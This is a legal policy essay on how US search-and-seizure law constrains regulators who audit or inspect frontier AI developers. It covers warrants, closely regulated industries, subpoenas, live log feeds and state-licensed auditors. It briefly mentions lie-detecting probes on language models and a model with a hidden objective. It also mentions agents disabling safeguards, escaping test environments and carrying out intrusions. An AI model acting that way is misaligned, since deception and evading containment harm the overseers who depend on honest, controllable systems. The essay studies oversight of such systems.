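In the third task, the auditor had to distinguish lies from honest replies by language models from Mistral, Google, Meta and Alibaba, which had 24 billion to 72 billion parameters. Access to one hidden layer made a crucial difference, while more data and computing power helped modestly. When the researchers tested the probes on kinds of lies missing from the probes' training data, deeper access did not always help, but more computing power still did.

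These results support narrower demands in some cases. An agency investigating whether a model treats two groups differently could begin with a large allowance of queries, without requesting the weights. To check whether the model lies, it could ask for access to one layer's activations, the numbers that layer produces, and run its probe on the developer's machines so that only the scores left the developer's systems. If the agency suspected the developer of substituting answers, it would have good reason to insist on deeper access and should be wary of an offer of more queries instead.

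The experiment cannot show exactly how much computing power would make up for reduced access to a frontier model, because most of the models tested were tiny classifiers and the researchers measured computing power by the size of the auditor's probe. It therefore does not show that a developer could offer a large amount of processor time in place of access to weights. The scores are also a minimum, since a better auditing method might score higher with the same resources. The researchers did not vary access to experiment logs, training records or staff, though they suggest that others could extend the method to documentation and logs.

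Other work suggests that harder questions require deeper access. Goyal and colleagues cite an auditing game in which a team with access to a model's weights and training data found the model's hidden objective, while a team limited to ordinary queries did not. A regulator looking for an unknown flaw cannot always say in advance which layer or document will reveal it. A sensible statute would let the reviewer start with the least sensitive material that could answer a specific question, and ask for more after explaining why the first set was inadequate. OpenAI followed roughly that course when it gave METR's team a broader set of transcripts after the team reported that the first was incomplete. Under a statute, however, the reviewer would not have to wait for an invitation from the company.

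## When inspectors need a warrant to enter

Even when a statute entitles officials to see a developer's safety research, the developer may still refuse to let them in. The Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and limits when courts may issue warrants, then determines whether officials can enter without a warrant. They need one at most businesses, but the Supreme Court has made exceptions for emergencies and for a handful of closely regulated industries. No court has decided whether frontier AI development is one of those industries.

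### Homes, warehouses and workplaces

Before 1967, the Supreme Court let officials carry out reasonable regulatory inspections without a warrant. The Court changed that rule in *Camara v. Municipal Court*. Judge Hartz recounts the facts in *Johnson v. Smith* (2024), a federal appeals decision about dog kennels. On a routine annual visit to a San Francisco apartment building, a housing inspector learned that a tenant, Roland Camara, was living in a ground-floor space not permitted for residential use. Camara repeatedly refused to let inspectors in without a warrant, and the city prosecuted him. The Court ruled for Camara, reasoning that without a warrant an occupant cannot tell whether the city needs to inspect, how far the inspector may search, or whether the inspector has authority to be there. The Court also called it "anomalous" to protect people fully only when the police suspect them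 of a crime, in a passage quoted in Justia's *Searches and Inspections in Noncriminal Cases*.

On the same day, in *See v. City of Seattle*, the Court extended the rule to the private areas of business premises. It reversed the conviction of a warehouse owner who had refused to let a fire inspector in without a warrant. An official can still enter a company's reception area as any member of the public can, and could presumably try its public chatbot, but the research floor and internal network are private.

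The closest precedent for a broad AI safety law is *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978). The Occupational Safety and Health Act let federal inspectors search the working areas of almost any business without a warrant. An inspector arrived at an electrical and plumbing firm, said nobody had complained about it, and asked to inspect it. The manager refused. The government argued that a warrant requirement would give employers time to hide hazards, overburden inspectors and courts, and add little to employers' privacy.

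The Court rejected all of this. It expected most companies to consent. If one refused, an inspector could get a warrant without telling the company and then return unannounced. A warrant would assure the owner that the search was reasonable, that a statute authorised it, and that officials had a neutral plan for choosing which businesses to inspect. Without warrants, inspectors had almost unlimited discretion over whom to search and when.

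An AI law that allowed inspections of every company using AI would closely resemble the workplace safety law. A law that covered only a few frontier developers would be easier to distinguish.

### What an administrative warrant requires

Police searching for evidence of a crime must normally show probable cause to believe they will find it in a particular place. A regulator can get an administrative warrant by showing less. It may show specific evidence of a violation at the site, such as a credible complaint from an employee. Or, without suspecting the company of anything, it may show that the site was selected under a reasonable, neutral inspection plan. Under *Camara*, such a plan can consider the time since the last inspection, the type of building and the condition of the area.

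An AI regulator might plan to inspect every developer above a computing threshold once a year, or before each major release. Before issuing a warrant, a judge would check that the developer met the plan's criteria and that the statute authorised the inspection. The judge would refuse a warrant if the plan selected developers because they had recently criticised the regulator.

The warrant must also limit the search, and a judge may refuse an application that asks for too much. In Texas in 2025, immigration officers sought an administrative warrant to search the locked rooms of a business for people without lawful status, and to investigate whether it routinely employed unauthorised workers. Magistrate Judge Andrew Edison refused on 27 May and turned down a similar application on 9 June, according to the law blog Inside Privacy.

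Edison had to address *Blackie's House of Beef v. Castillo* (1981), in which a federal appeals court approved an administrative warrant for a workplace immigration raid. Employers then faced no penalty for hiring undocumented workers, but Congress added civil and criminal penalties in 1986. Edison therefore regarded such a search as "inherently criminal" and required the government to meet the standard for a criminal warrant. He also objected that the officers wanted to search anywhere in the business for anyone they believed to be undocumented, and he held that administrative warrants cannot authorise seizing people. Another judge could still follow *Blackie's*, because a magistrate judge's ruling does not bind other courts.

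The rulings matter for AI because a safety statute may well make it a crime to file false reports or conceal incidents. Criminal penalties alone should not rule out administrative warrants. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the Supreme Court accepted that a state can address the same problem with both inspections and prosecutions, even if inspectors are likely to find evidence of crime. But an agency would be in a weak legal position if it used a routine inspection to gather evidence for prosecuting a particular executive. The request should name the systems and types of record it covers, since a request to search every server for any sign of unsafe conduct would be open to Edison's objection.

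### If the company refuses

Unless an exception applies, a company can refuse a warrantless inspection without punishment. The inspector then asks a judge for a warrant, usually without the company present. In the Kansas kennel case, both sides agreed that an official there could get a search warrant in 15 minutes or less. A federal judge might take longer over a complicated request to examine an AI company's computers, but an inspector who expects the company to refuse can get the warrant before setting out.

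A company that refuses entry despite a warrant risks being held in contempt of court. It can ask the judge to cancel or narrow the warrant, or challenge the search afterwards. It can also consent to part of an inspection, for example by opening its evaluation logs but not its staff's messages. Permission to enter does not oblige employees to answer questions, so the statute would have to grant a separate power to require interviews.

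### Closely regulated industries

The Supreme Court began making exceptions for certain industries three years after *Camara*. In *Colonnade Catering Corp. v. United States* (1970), a federal agent attending a party at a New York catering business noticed a possible liquor-tax violation. When agents returned and the company's president refused to unlock the storeroom, one of them broke the lock and took bottles. The Court noted that English and colonial laws had allowed warrantless inspections of liquor businesses, as had a federal law of 1791, the year the states ratified the Fourth Amendment. It concluded that Congress could authorise such inspections. The caterer won anyway, because the statute punished refusal with a fine and did not authorise agents to break in. An AI law would therefore need to specify what inspectors may do when a company refuses.

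*United States v. Biswell* (1972) extended the exception to gun dealers, though federal gun regulation had a much shorter history. An agent had found two illegal sawn-off rifles in a licensed pawnshop owner's storeroom. The Court reasoned that inspectors needed surprise because guns, unlike building-code violations, are easy to hide quickly. It also thought the dealer could expect little privacy, since he had chosen a heavily regulated trade, accepted a federal licence, and received a copy of the rules every year.

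*Donovan v. Dewey* (1981) concerned a stone quarry. Federal law required at least four inspections a year of underground mines and two of surface mines, without advance notice. The quarry's operator argued that quarries had come under federal regulation only in 1966. The Court replied that the age of a regulatory scheme is important but cannot be decisive, because treating it as decisive would lead to "absurd results" for new and dangerous industries such as nuclear power. The Court also approved of how the law handled refusals. Inspectors could not force their way in and had to ask a court for an order, which gave the operator a chance to raise any special privacy concern.

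In *Burger*, police officers inspected a New York junkyard that dismantled cars and found stolen vehicles and parts. The inspection law was less than ten years old, but the Court treated car dismantling as a new branch of the old junk trade, which the city had inspected without warrants for at least 140 years. It also counted 38 states with similar laws. Even in a closely regulated industry, the Court held, a warrantless inspection is reasonable only if it meets three conditions:

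1. A substantial government interest must lie behind the regulatory scheme.
2. Warrantless inspections must be necessary to further that scheme.
3. The inspection programme must be certain and regular enough to provide an adequate substitute for a warrant.

To satisfy the third condition, the law must make clear to owners that inspections will happen and what they cover, and must limit inspectors' discretion over time, place and scope. The New York law allowed inspections only during business hours and only of vehicles, parts and the records dealers had to keep.

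### How Patel narrowed the exception

Los Angeles required hotels to record details about their guests and show the register to any police officer on demand. An owner who refused faced up to six months in jail and a $1,000 fine. The Supreme Court struck the rule down in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). It emphasised that in 45 years it had recognised only four closely regulated industries in which warrantless inspections could be allowed: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and automobile junkyards.

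The Court said that "nothing inherent in the operation of hotels" posed a clear and significant risk to the public. Hotels needed licences and had to meet sanitary standards, but if such rules were enough, almost any business would qualify. The city also failed two of the *Burger* conditions. It had not shown that surprise searches without a warrant were necessary, and officers could search any hotel as often as they liked.

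For businesses outside the exception, *Patel* requires precompliance review, which lets an owner have a neutral decision-maker consider an official's demand before facing a penalty for refusing it. The Court did not prescribe a procedure and expected few owners to object. If officers suspected that a hotel would alter its register, they could guard the register until a judge ruled.

Lower courts have treated more than those four industries as closely regulated. Hartz cites decisions upholding warrantless inspections of commercial trucks, underground petrol tanks and day-care centres in people's homes. But in 2023 the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, refused to treat charter fishing boats as closely regulated merely because commercial fishing might be, and warned against defining an industry too broadly.

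### Kennels, lobster boats and hired cars

Three recent disputes show how much the outcome can depend on the court and on what the parties concede.

#### The Kansas kennel

Scott Johnson trains other people's hunting dogs on his Kansas homestead. State law let inspectors visit unannounced and without a warrant, and treated accepting a licence as consent. Johnson and his wife challenged the law. A trial judge dismissed their case, but in June 2024 the Tenth Circuit, the appeals court for Kansas and five other states, sent it back. Judge Hartz wrote that courts should consider the industry's history of warrantless inspections, how extensive and intrusive its regulation is, whether other jurisdictions have similar schemes, and whether the industry would threaten the public if unregulated. He found that only nine states appeared to allow routine surprise inspections of boarding and training kennels.

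After a trial, Judge Kathryn Vratil ruled for the couple on 11 June 2025 (animallaw.info's *Johnson v. Smith*, 2025, reproduces the opinion). Kansas had conceded that running such a kennel is not inherently dangerous. It had also been able to seek administrative warrants since 2012 but had never done so, which made it difficult to argue that warrants would not work. Vratil permanently banned routine, unannounced inspections of these kennels without a warrant. She also held that Kansas could not make a licence conditional on consent to such inspections, because the inspections themselves were unconstitutional. Her order did not affect inspections with a warrant, initial licensing inspections or visits prompted by complaints. The state agriculture department says it is complying, according to AgWeb's *Warrantless Searches of Private Homesteads by State Officials Ruled Unconstitutional*. There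 appears to have been no appeal.

#### The Maine lobster boats

Maine requires lobstermen with federal permits to carry GPS trackers. Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that supported the challenge to this rule, told the Supreme Court that the tracker reports a boat's position every minute, even when the boat is docked or on a family trip. Maine wants the data to assess lobster stocks and improve enforcement offshore. The First Circuit upheld the rule as a valid administrative search in *Thompson v. Wilson* on 18 November 2025.

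According to the Cato Institute, the First Circuit read *Burger* to require that warrantless searches in general be necessary, but that the particular method only reasonably serve the government's interest. That reading would help an AI regulator a great deal, because the regulator would not have to prove that its chosen form of access was the only one that worked. The court also saw no need for precompliance review in a closely regulated industry. Liberty Justice Center (2026), which like Cato supported the lobstermen, objects that *Patel* did not remove that protection from such businesses.

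The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 5 October 2026 (ABC News, *Supreme Court declines to hear case of a lobster fisherman who opposes boat tracking*, 2026). The First Circuit's decision stands, though the Court does not endorse a ruling by declining to review it. The precedent may also be narrower than it looks, because the lobstermen conceded that their fishery was closely regulated, according to Casemine, a case-commentary site. An AI developer would contest that point most strongly.

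#### The New York car service

New York City requires car services to report the time, driver and location of every trip. Wheely, a ride-hailing company that advertises its privacy, sued over the requirement and lost on 10 April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *NYC Defeats Privacy Challenge to Ride-Share Trip-Reporting Rules* (2026). Judge Colleen McMahon found the business closely regulated. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which disputes her reasoning, reports that she relied on the city's detailed rules on ownership, background checks, vehicles and drivers' contracts, and on the risks the business poses to the public. The reporting duty was only about a decade old, though taxis had faced a similar one since 1997.

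The Chamber, the country's main business lobby, argues that if a large number of rules is enough, a regulator can shrink a company's constitutional rights by writing more rules. McMahon also held that the companies had precompliance review because they could challenge the rules in state court before paying any penalty. The Chamber calls this circular because, if the chance to sue is enough to make a demand constitutional, every such suit will fail. Wheely's appeal to the Second Circuit was pending in August 2026. A ruling for the city would give an AI regulator a precedent for relying on recent but extensive rules.

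### Is frontier AI closely regulated?

A regulator's best argument for inspecting without a warrant is that AI is dangerous. *Dewey* rejected the idea that a hazardous industry could escape warrantless inspection merely by being new, and Hartz took the nuclear example to mean that an industry with no history of its own can qualify if it presents a substantial new threat. A model that could help someone design a pathogen seems more dangerous to the public than a junkyard. AI agents have already caused intrusions, including the one at Hugging Face in July 2026.

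A licensing statute would strengthen the argument, because a developer that accepted a licence and detailed safety rules would have little reason to be surprised by an inspection. Legislating early, while frontier AI is only a few years old, might also help. In 2016 the Third Circuit, the appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, doubted that the government could make an industry closely regulated just by ordering inspections of it, particularly if the industry had existed long before the law.

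Developers would reply that most of the factors in the kennel case favour them. AI laboratories have no history of warrantless inspection. As of December 2026, no federal statute licenses frontier models, and AI has nothing like the 38 state laws that the Court counted in *Burger*. The Court's comment about nuclear power was an aside in a case about quarries, and the federal government had by then licensed nuclear plants for decades. After *Patel*, general privacy, employment and consumer laws add little to the regulator's case because they apply to companies of every kind.

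A regulator and a developer would also disagree about how to define the industry. Software as a whole is not closely regulated, so the regulator would want a narrow category, such as training models above a specified level of capability. The developer might try to narrow it further by separating research on in-house models from the sale of public ones. That argument is weaker if the in-house models are more dangerous, because the exception would be justified by the hazard.

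On the present record, a developer would probably win. A federal licensing law with detailed safety rules and congressional findings about specific hazards would make the question close. The answer could then vary by federal circuit. Hartz notes that the Eighth Circuit seems to require an industry to be dangerous before it can count as closely regulated, while the Fifth, Sixth and Seventh treat danger as one factor among several.

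### The Burger conditions inside an AI laboratory

If a court accepted frontier AI as a closely regulated industry, the regulator would still have to meet the three *Burger* conditions. Preventing mass-casualty attacks is a substantial interest. But Hartz requires a factual link between the regulated business and the harm, and in the kennel case a general concern for animal welfare was not enough. Congress could establish the link by recording evidence from tests and incidents when it passed the law. Its findings would be more convincing for models with dangerous capabilities than for every product a frontier developer sells.

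Necessity is harder to show. An employee could delete an experiment log or replace a test result in seconds, much faster than a mine operator could shore up a tunnel. In that respect, AI records resemble the guns in *Biswell*. But hotel registers are easy to falsify too, and *Patel* still held that officers could get a warrant in advance or guard the register. An AI regulator could similarly order a developer to preserve its logs while a judge considered the warrant request. A statute could also require developers to keep copies that staff cannot alter, which would make inspections more reliable but weaken the argument for entering without a warrant.

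The government may also need evidence from practice that warrantless searches are necessary. Hartz cites a case about precious-metal dealers in which only one dealer in three years had refused to show an inspector its records, so the court saw no need for warrantless searches. AI regulators don't yet have comparable evidence. If developers cooperated with most inspections, that would weaken the regulator's case for searching without a warrant.

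A carefully drafted statute could provide an adequate substitute for a warrant. Kansas lost its case, but the court accepted its rules on this point because they set inspection intervals and limited visits to weekdays between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m. An AI statute could specify the number of visits, the types of record and the reasons for any additional inspection, but a power to examine "all relevant systems at any time" would not meet the requirement.

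The scope of an inspection is hard to define because a developer's computers may hold millions of users' conversations, customers' code, and employees' medical and personnel records, most of which has nothing to do with how the company tested a model. An AI inspector with broad access could read a journalist's conversations with a chatbot while looking for a safety log, whereas a junkyard inspector who checks serial numbers sees little of anyone's private life. A better law would follow *Burger* and limit inspectors to records that the developer must keep, such as evaluation results, agent transcripts and incident reports. It could allow access to users' conversations only if an incident involved them.

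The limits should also differ between offices and data centres. At an office, an inspector could read logs on a company computer and see how staff control access to a model. An inspector walking through a data centre could confirm how many chips are there and who can reach them, but would learn almost nothing about what a model did in testing. Data centres may also belong to another company and hold the work of unrelated customers, so the inspection power would have to cover the building's owner without exposing those customers' data.

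Warrantless entry is therefore a poor basis for an AI inspection law. Regulators would gain little, because a judge can issue a warrant for a routine inspection without evidence of wrongdoing and without warning the company. They would also face years of litigation over whether AI is closely regulated. The Kansas ruling shows that a clause treating a licence as consent would not avoid the problem. An inspection that complies with the Fourth Amendment is also less exposed to the takings claim that succeeded in *Cedar Point*.

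### When an emergency excuses a warrant

Officials may enter any business, however lightly regulated, without a warrant in an emergency that leaves no time to get one. *Camara* mentioned earlier cases in which officials had seized spoiled food and enforced a health quarantine.

*Michigan v. Tyler* (1978) shows where the exception ends. Firefighters could enter a burning building without a warrant and seize evidence of the fire's cause that was in plain view. When smoke, steam and darkness interrupted their investigation, the Court let them return at daylight to finish it. They needed an administrative warrant for later visits to investigate the cause, and a criminal warrant once they had probable cause to suspect arson and wanted more evidence for a prosecution. In *Michigan v. Clifford* (1984), the Court refused to excuse a warrantless search of a private home that began at 1:30 p.m. Firefighters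 had put out the fire by 7 a.m.

An AI agent attacking a hospital's network could create the same kind of emergency. If the developer could not or would not shut the agent down, officials could probably enter its premises without a warrant to do so. Entry would be harder to justify if a model had only scored badly on a test the previous week, because officials would have had time to ask a judge for a warrant. Once the developer had stopped an attack, inspectors would need consent or a warrant to investigate how it had trained the agent, unless evidence was about to disappear.

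## Demands for records, continuous access and auditors acting for the state

A reviewer can usually find out how a model behaved in testing without entering the developer's building, because an agency can order the developer to send its evaluation results, agent transcripts and incident files. The agency usually does this with an administrative subpoena, which is an order to produce records or testimony. The Fourth Amendment applies to subpoenas, but an agency has to prove far less than it would for a warrant, partly because the company searches its own records and can object before handing anything over.

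### What an agency must show

In *Oklahoma Press Publishing Co. v. Walling* (1946), the Labor Department wanted records from newspaper companies to check whether they were obeying the federal wage law. The companies argued that the department first had to show that the law applied to them. The Supreme Court disagreed, because finding that out was one purpose of the investigation. It required only that Congress had authorised the inquiry, that the records were relevant to it, and that the demand was not too broad or too vague.

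The Court gave the government even more latitude in *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950). The Federal Trade Commission had ordered salt producers to report on how they were complying with an earlier order against anticompetitive practices. The Court compared an agency to a grand jury, which may investigate because it suspects a violation or just to make sure there is none. It said that even "official curiosity" could justify the demand, and that corporations cannot claim the same privacy as individuals.

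An AI regulator with a statutory power to investigate model safety could therefore demand records without any evidence of wrongdoing. A request for every hacking evaluation of one model in the six months before its release, including abandoned runs, would almost certainly pass. A request for "all documents concerning safety" might fail, because at a frontier developer that could mean half the company's files. Authority may be the harder requirement at present, because the Commerce Department's testing centre works through voluntary agreements and appears to have no subpoena power of its own. Congress would have to grant that power.

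### How a company contests a subpoena

A federal agency usually cannot punish a company for ignoring its subpoena. The company can ask the agency to narrow the demand. If they cannot agree, the agency must ask a district court to enforce the subpoena, and the company can raise its objections there. The company risks contempt only if it defies the court's order. In *Donovan v. Lone Steer* (1984), the Supreme Court held that this procedure was enough protection for a North Dakota motel and restaurant, so the Labor Department did not need a warrant to demand its payroll records.

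Companies seldom defeat a subpoena completely, but judges can refuse to enforce one that an agency issued in bad faith. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the plaintiffs in *Coe v. Blanche* say that several federal courts quashed or limited Justice Department subpoenas for records of transgender minors' medical care, and that the department then turned to grand juries. A developer could try to argue bad faith if it received a sweeping demand soon after criticising the administration.

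State attorneys general issue subpoenas too, and usually enforce them in state courts. According to the case summary *Docket 24-781*, the Supreme Court has held that a nonprofit facing a state demand for donor information can challenge the demand in federal court before a state court enforces it. That ruling concerned First Amendment claims, so it would help a nonprofit evaluator protect donor information more than it would help a developer protect logs.

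Litigation can also take longer than the period between a model's final tests and its release. A statute could set a deadline for the court's decision.

### No corporate right to silence

A company cannot refuse a subpoena by claiming the Fifth Amendment privilege against self-incrimination. In *Hale v. Henkel* (1906), the Supreme Court held that only people have this privilege. It reasoned that a corporation gets its powers from the state, which may check whether the corporation has abused them. The Court also held that corporations have some Fourth Amendment protection, and it found the subpoena in that case far too broad.

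The employee who keeps the records cannot refuse either. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the president of two small companies had to produce their books even though doing so might incriminate him. Prosecutors could use the books against him, but could not tell a jury that he had handed them over.

In an interview, by contrast, an engineer may refuse to answer questions about a concealed incident if the answers could incriminate the engineer personally, but not merely to protect the company. An AI agent's transcript has no such protection because it is a company record. The developer keeps its attorney-client privilege, so it could withhold an account of the incident that staff wrote for its lawyers, but it could not shield the original logs by sending the lawyers a copy.

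### Reports without a subpoena

A legislature can also require companies to send information whenever a specified event occurs. In the main precedent, *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld a rule under the Bank Secrecy Act that required banks to report cash transactions of more than $10,000. It reasoned that the banks were parties to the transactions and that the reports were limited and related to a legitimate purpose. The Act also made banks keep copies of customers' cheques. The Court held that this was not a search, because officials still needed legal process to see the copies. Two justices in the majority warned that a much wider reporting rule would raise difficult constitutional questions.

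A duty to report each time a model escapes its test environment resembles the rule on reporting large cash transactions. It covers a specific event in which the developer is directly involved, and the company doesn't have to hand over most of its records. A duty to send the regulator every log every month is much harder to defend. New York City had difficulty defending a similar requirement for home rentals.

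#### Airbnb's booking records

New York State bans most apartment rentals of less than 30 days unless a permanent resident stays in the home. To find violations, New York City passed a law in 2018 requiring platforms such as Airbnb and HomeAway to report all their short-term rentals every month. Each entry had to include the rental's address, the host's name and contact details, the listing's web address, whether the host had let all or part of the home, the number of days rented, the platform's fees, and any rent the platform had passed on to the host, with details of the host's account. Had the law applied in 2016, it would have covered more than 700,000 bookings on Airbnb alone.

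The maximum fine for each missing or inaccurate listing was the greater of $1,500 and the platform's fees from that listing over the past year. Under the city's first reading of the law, Airbnb could have owed more than $1 billion for a year of non-compliance. *Fourth Amendment Limits NYC's Demands for Airbnb Customer Records*, on Eric Goldman's blog, puts the possible total at still $360 million after the city made concessions in court.

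In *Airbnb, Inc. v. City of N.Y.* (Engelmayer, 2019), a federal judge blocked the law before it took effect. He rejected the city's argument that the information belonged to the hosts, and held that the platforms had their own privacy interest in it because rivals could exploit their customer data and customers might leave if the platforms did not keep it private.

Two features of the law favoured the city. No official would enter the platforms' offices, and the law fixed the required data in advance, so officials could not single out a company. But Engelmayer called the scale of the demand "breathtaking". He compared the law to an identical subpoena sent to every platform every month, forever, with no reason to suspect any particular host. The city had sent the two companies only 15 targeted subpoenas, too few to show that targeted subpoenas did not work.

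The law also gave platforms no neutral forum to contest a month's demand before facing a fine. The city replied that the lawsuit provided this review. Engelmayer disagreed, because the suit could test only the law as a whole, and a platform might have good objections to a particular month's demand. He accepted that electronic records are easy to copy, which weakens a company's complaint about the burden, but he did not think this justified collecting all of them. He wrote that, by the same logic, the city could demand every patient record each month to look for billing fraud.

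The ruling was preliminary. The city and Airbnb settled in 2020 and the city adopted a narrower law, so no appeals court reviewed Engelmayer's reasoning.

#### The opposite result for car services

Judge McMahon of the same court upheld the trip-reporting rules that Wheely had challenged. *Brief for Plaintiffs-Appellants*, by Wheely's lawyers Bershteyn, Drylewski and colleagues (2026), says that the monthly reports locate each pickup and drop-off to within about three feet. The reports omit passengers' names, but the brief cites research in which limited location data was enough to identify 95 per cent of individuals.

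McMahon found that car services were closely regulated, while Engelmayer did not think home-sharing was. McMahon also gave more weight than Engelmayer to the fact that the rules fix what companies must report and when. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects that predictability does not improve a rule that requires everything all the time. It proposes that companies keep the trip records and that the city subpoena the relevant ones after an accident or complaint.

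That proposal would suit many AI records. A developer could keep its agent transcripts, send the regulator a periodic summary of its test results, and produce the transcripts behind any result the regulator questions. An AI regulator would also have an advantage over the city, because a developer's safety tests record the conduct that the regulator supervises, while most of the hosts in Airbnb's database were not suspected of anything.

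#### The people in the data

Customers may have no say in what happens to their information in these databases. Under the third-party doctrine, people generally lose their Fourth Amendment claim to information that they voluntarily give to a company. Hans (2018), in *Curing Administrative Search Decay*, argues that only the business can then object to a regulator's demand, even when the information is about its users. A business that wants a good relationship with its regulator may choose not to object.

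Hans gives a 2014 example of what can follow. New York's taxi commission had released trip records under a public-records law after disguising the numbers that identified cars and drivers. A computer scientist recovered the original numbers. A graduate student then traced celebrities' individual trips using photographs of them that showed the taxi's number.

In early cases on regulatory inspections, courts expected searches to intrude little on privacy and to be used only where other methods would fail. Hans argues that courts have since relaxed these requirements, and proposes restoring them by requiring agencies to tailor each search narrowly to its purpose. For AI, this rule would matter most for logs containing users' conversations. A regulator studying how often a model helps with hacking could start with the developer's counts and a sample of conversations with the names removed.

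Federal statute may already protect users' conversations with chatbots. The Stored Communications Act limits what certain online services may disclose to the government, which needs anything from a subpoena to a warrant, depending on the data. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) reports that investigators seem to be using warrants under the Act to get chatbot data. Legislators drafting an AI safety law would have to specify how its powers fit with the Act.

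### Live feeds and standing logins

A regulator that wants to see problems as they happen could require a live copy of a developer's safety logs, or a monitoring feed that sends an alert when an agent tries to disable a safeguard. It could also demand standing credentials, a login that officials can use at any time. No court appears to have decided how the Fourth Amendment applies to any of these demands at an AI company.

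Courts have mostly dealt with continuous monitoring in transport. In 2014 a New York taxi driver lost a challenge to a system that used GPS to log his on-duty trips and fares (Midpage, *El Nahal v. Yassky*, 2014). In 2016 the Seventh Circuit upheld a rule requiring electronic devices that record truckers' driving hours. The First Circuit's lobster-boat ruling allowed minute-by-minute tracking. The last two decisions relied on the industry being closely regulated. A live AI log would reveal far more than the few simple facts these three systems recorded.

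#### Two rulings on phone records

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), police had obtained a robbery suspect's past locations from phone companies without a warrant. The Supreme Court held that this was a search even though the companies held the records. The government had ordered one of the companies to produce seven days of data, and the Court left open whether obtaining data for a shorter period would also be a search.

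The Supreme Court settled that point on 29 June in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). Police investigating a credit union robbery had obtained about two hours of Okello Chatrie's location data from Google. Six justices agreed that this was a search, though Justice Neil Gorsuch gave different reasons. The majority was concerned that officials could choose whichever hours they wanted from a complete record of someone's movements. It also doubted that a time limit would work, asking whether an officer allowed six hours of data free of constitutional limits could request another six after a half-hour break. The Court sent the case back to a lower court to decide whether the police's warrant was valid.

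These rulings help a developer less than they might seem to. *Hale* established in 1906 that a demand for a company's own records falls under the Fourth Amendment, so a developer needs to show that the demand is unreasonable, and *Carpenter* left the lenient subpoena test in place for most investigations. Both cases also concerned criminal suspects, and the Court emphasised how much a person's movements reveal about family, politics and religion. In *Chatrie* it described Google's location history as a personal journal and contrasted it with records that phone companies keep for their own business. The results of a model's hacking tests do not reveal a person's private life as location history does.

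Gorsuch would have asked whether the data was Chatrie's property. That approach would favor companies, because they control their logs and can exclude others from them, but no other justice joined his opinion.

Users have more to gain. The Supreme Court said that people reasonably regard things such as emails, documents and photographs as their own even when Google stores them, and private chatbot conversations seem similar. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) concludes that the decision casts serious doubt on the third-party doctrine for digital information. A live feed that includes users' conversations would therefore be much riskier for a regulator than one limited to internal tests.

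#### A series of subpoenas or one long search?

The answer probably depends on who chooses the data. If a statute specifies which events trigger an alert and what the alert contains, the feed is a duty to report at very short intervals. Engelmayer's comparison with repeated subpoenas fits such a feed well, and a court could review the specification before the feed starts. The narrower the feed, the more it resembles the bank reports in *Shultz*.

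A standing login is closer to an unending search. An official can choose at any time which experiment to read about, and nobody reviews the choice. By the Court's reasoning in *Chatrie*, dividing the access into separate sessions would not help much, because an official who opens only one file could still have opened any of them. A regulator could correctly reply that the material belongs to a company and is far less intimate than the data in *Chatrie*, but the official's choices would still go unreviewed.

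A statute could make a regulator's login easier to defend by limiting it to specified evaluation records, recording every query, and ending access after a fixed period unless a neutral official renews it. The developer should be able to object before access begins and whenever the regulator asks for more. For most purposes, though, an alert followed by a targeted request would give the regulator what it needs with much less legal risk.

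### When a private auditor acts for the state

The Fourth Amendment limits governments, so an auditor whom a developer hires by choice can read whatever the contract allows. But a government cannot avoid the Amendment by having a private company search on its behalf. The leading case is *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989).

Federal rules required railways to test workers for drugs and alcohol after major accidents, and allowed them to test after certain lesser incidents. The government argued that the optional tests were private. The Supreme Court disagreed because several facts together showed that the government had encouraged the tests and taken part in them. The government had overridden state laws and union agreements that stood in the way, and had forbidden railways to bargain away their power to test. Workers who refused a test had to leave their duties, and the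 government had a right to receive some of the results. The Court then upheld the tests as reasonable because impaired crews are dangerous.

Suppose a law requires every frontier developer to hire an auditor from a government-licensed list, as some bills on independent verification organizations would. Each feature of this arrangement affects the legal result differently.

Payment by the developer probably matters little. The railways carried out the optional tests themselves, and that did not make the tests private. The licence alone does not prove much either, because governments license accountants and doctors without becoming responsible for all their decisions. In *Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982), a Fourteenth Amendment case on a similar question, the Supreme Court held that extensive regulation and public funding did not turn nursing homes' decisions about patients into acts of the state,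 because those decisions depended on private medical judgement.

The legal duty to admit the auditor matters much more, as does the government's access to what the auditor finds. If the statute lists the systems that the developer must open, penalises refusal and sends the auditor's evidence to the regulator, the audit closely resembles the tests in *Skinner*, and a court would probably treat it as a government search. The argument is weaker if the developer chooses among competing firms, the auditor decides how to work, and the government receives only a conclusion. Even then, the audit would still be compulsory, and a court might find that sufficient.

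A 2016 decision about child-abuse images, *United States v. Ackerman*, suggests that special statutory powers also count in deciding whether a private body acts for the state. AOL's automatic filter flagged an email, and the company forwarded it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a private nonprofit, which opened it. Gorsuch, then a Tenth Circuit judge, wrote that the centre was a governmental entity, or at least the government's agent, because federal law gave it duties and powers that other private bodies lacked. An organisation with the sole legal right to audit frontier models would be in a similar position.

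If a court treated the auditor as an arm of the state, the audit could still be lawful, but it would have to be reasonable. The statute should therefore define the audit's scope and provide for precompliance review. A legislature could include these protections from the start, and they would be far less burdensome than years of litigation over the auditor's status.

In *United States v. Arthur Young & Co.* (1984), the Supreme Court let the IRS obtain an accounting firm's working papers about a client and refused to create a privilege for accountants. An AI regulator could similarly subpoena an auditor's notes unless a statute prevented it. The notes would help the regulator check the auditor's work, but a developer that expected a subpoena might tell the auditor less.

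### Consent written into a licence

A legislature might try to avoid these limits by making developers consent to inspection when they accept a licence. Courts enforce some such agreements. In *Zap v. United States* (1946), a contractor had agreed to let the government inspect his accounts in order to win Navy work. The Supreme Court held that he had given up his claim to privacy in records related to those contracts. A developer that sells models to the government could give the same consent, which would cover the records of that work.

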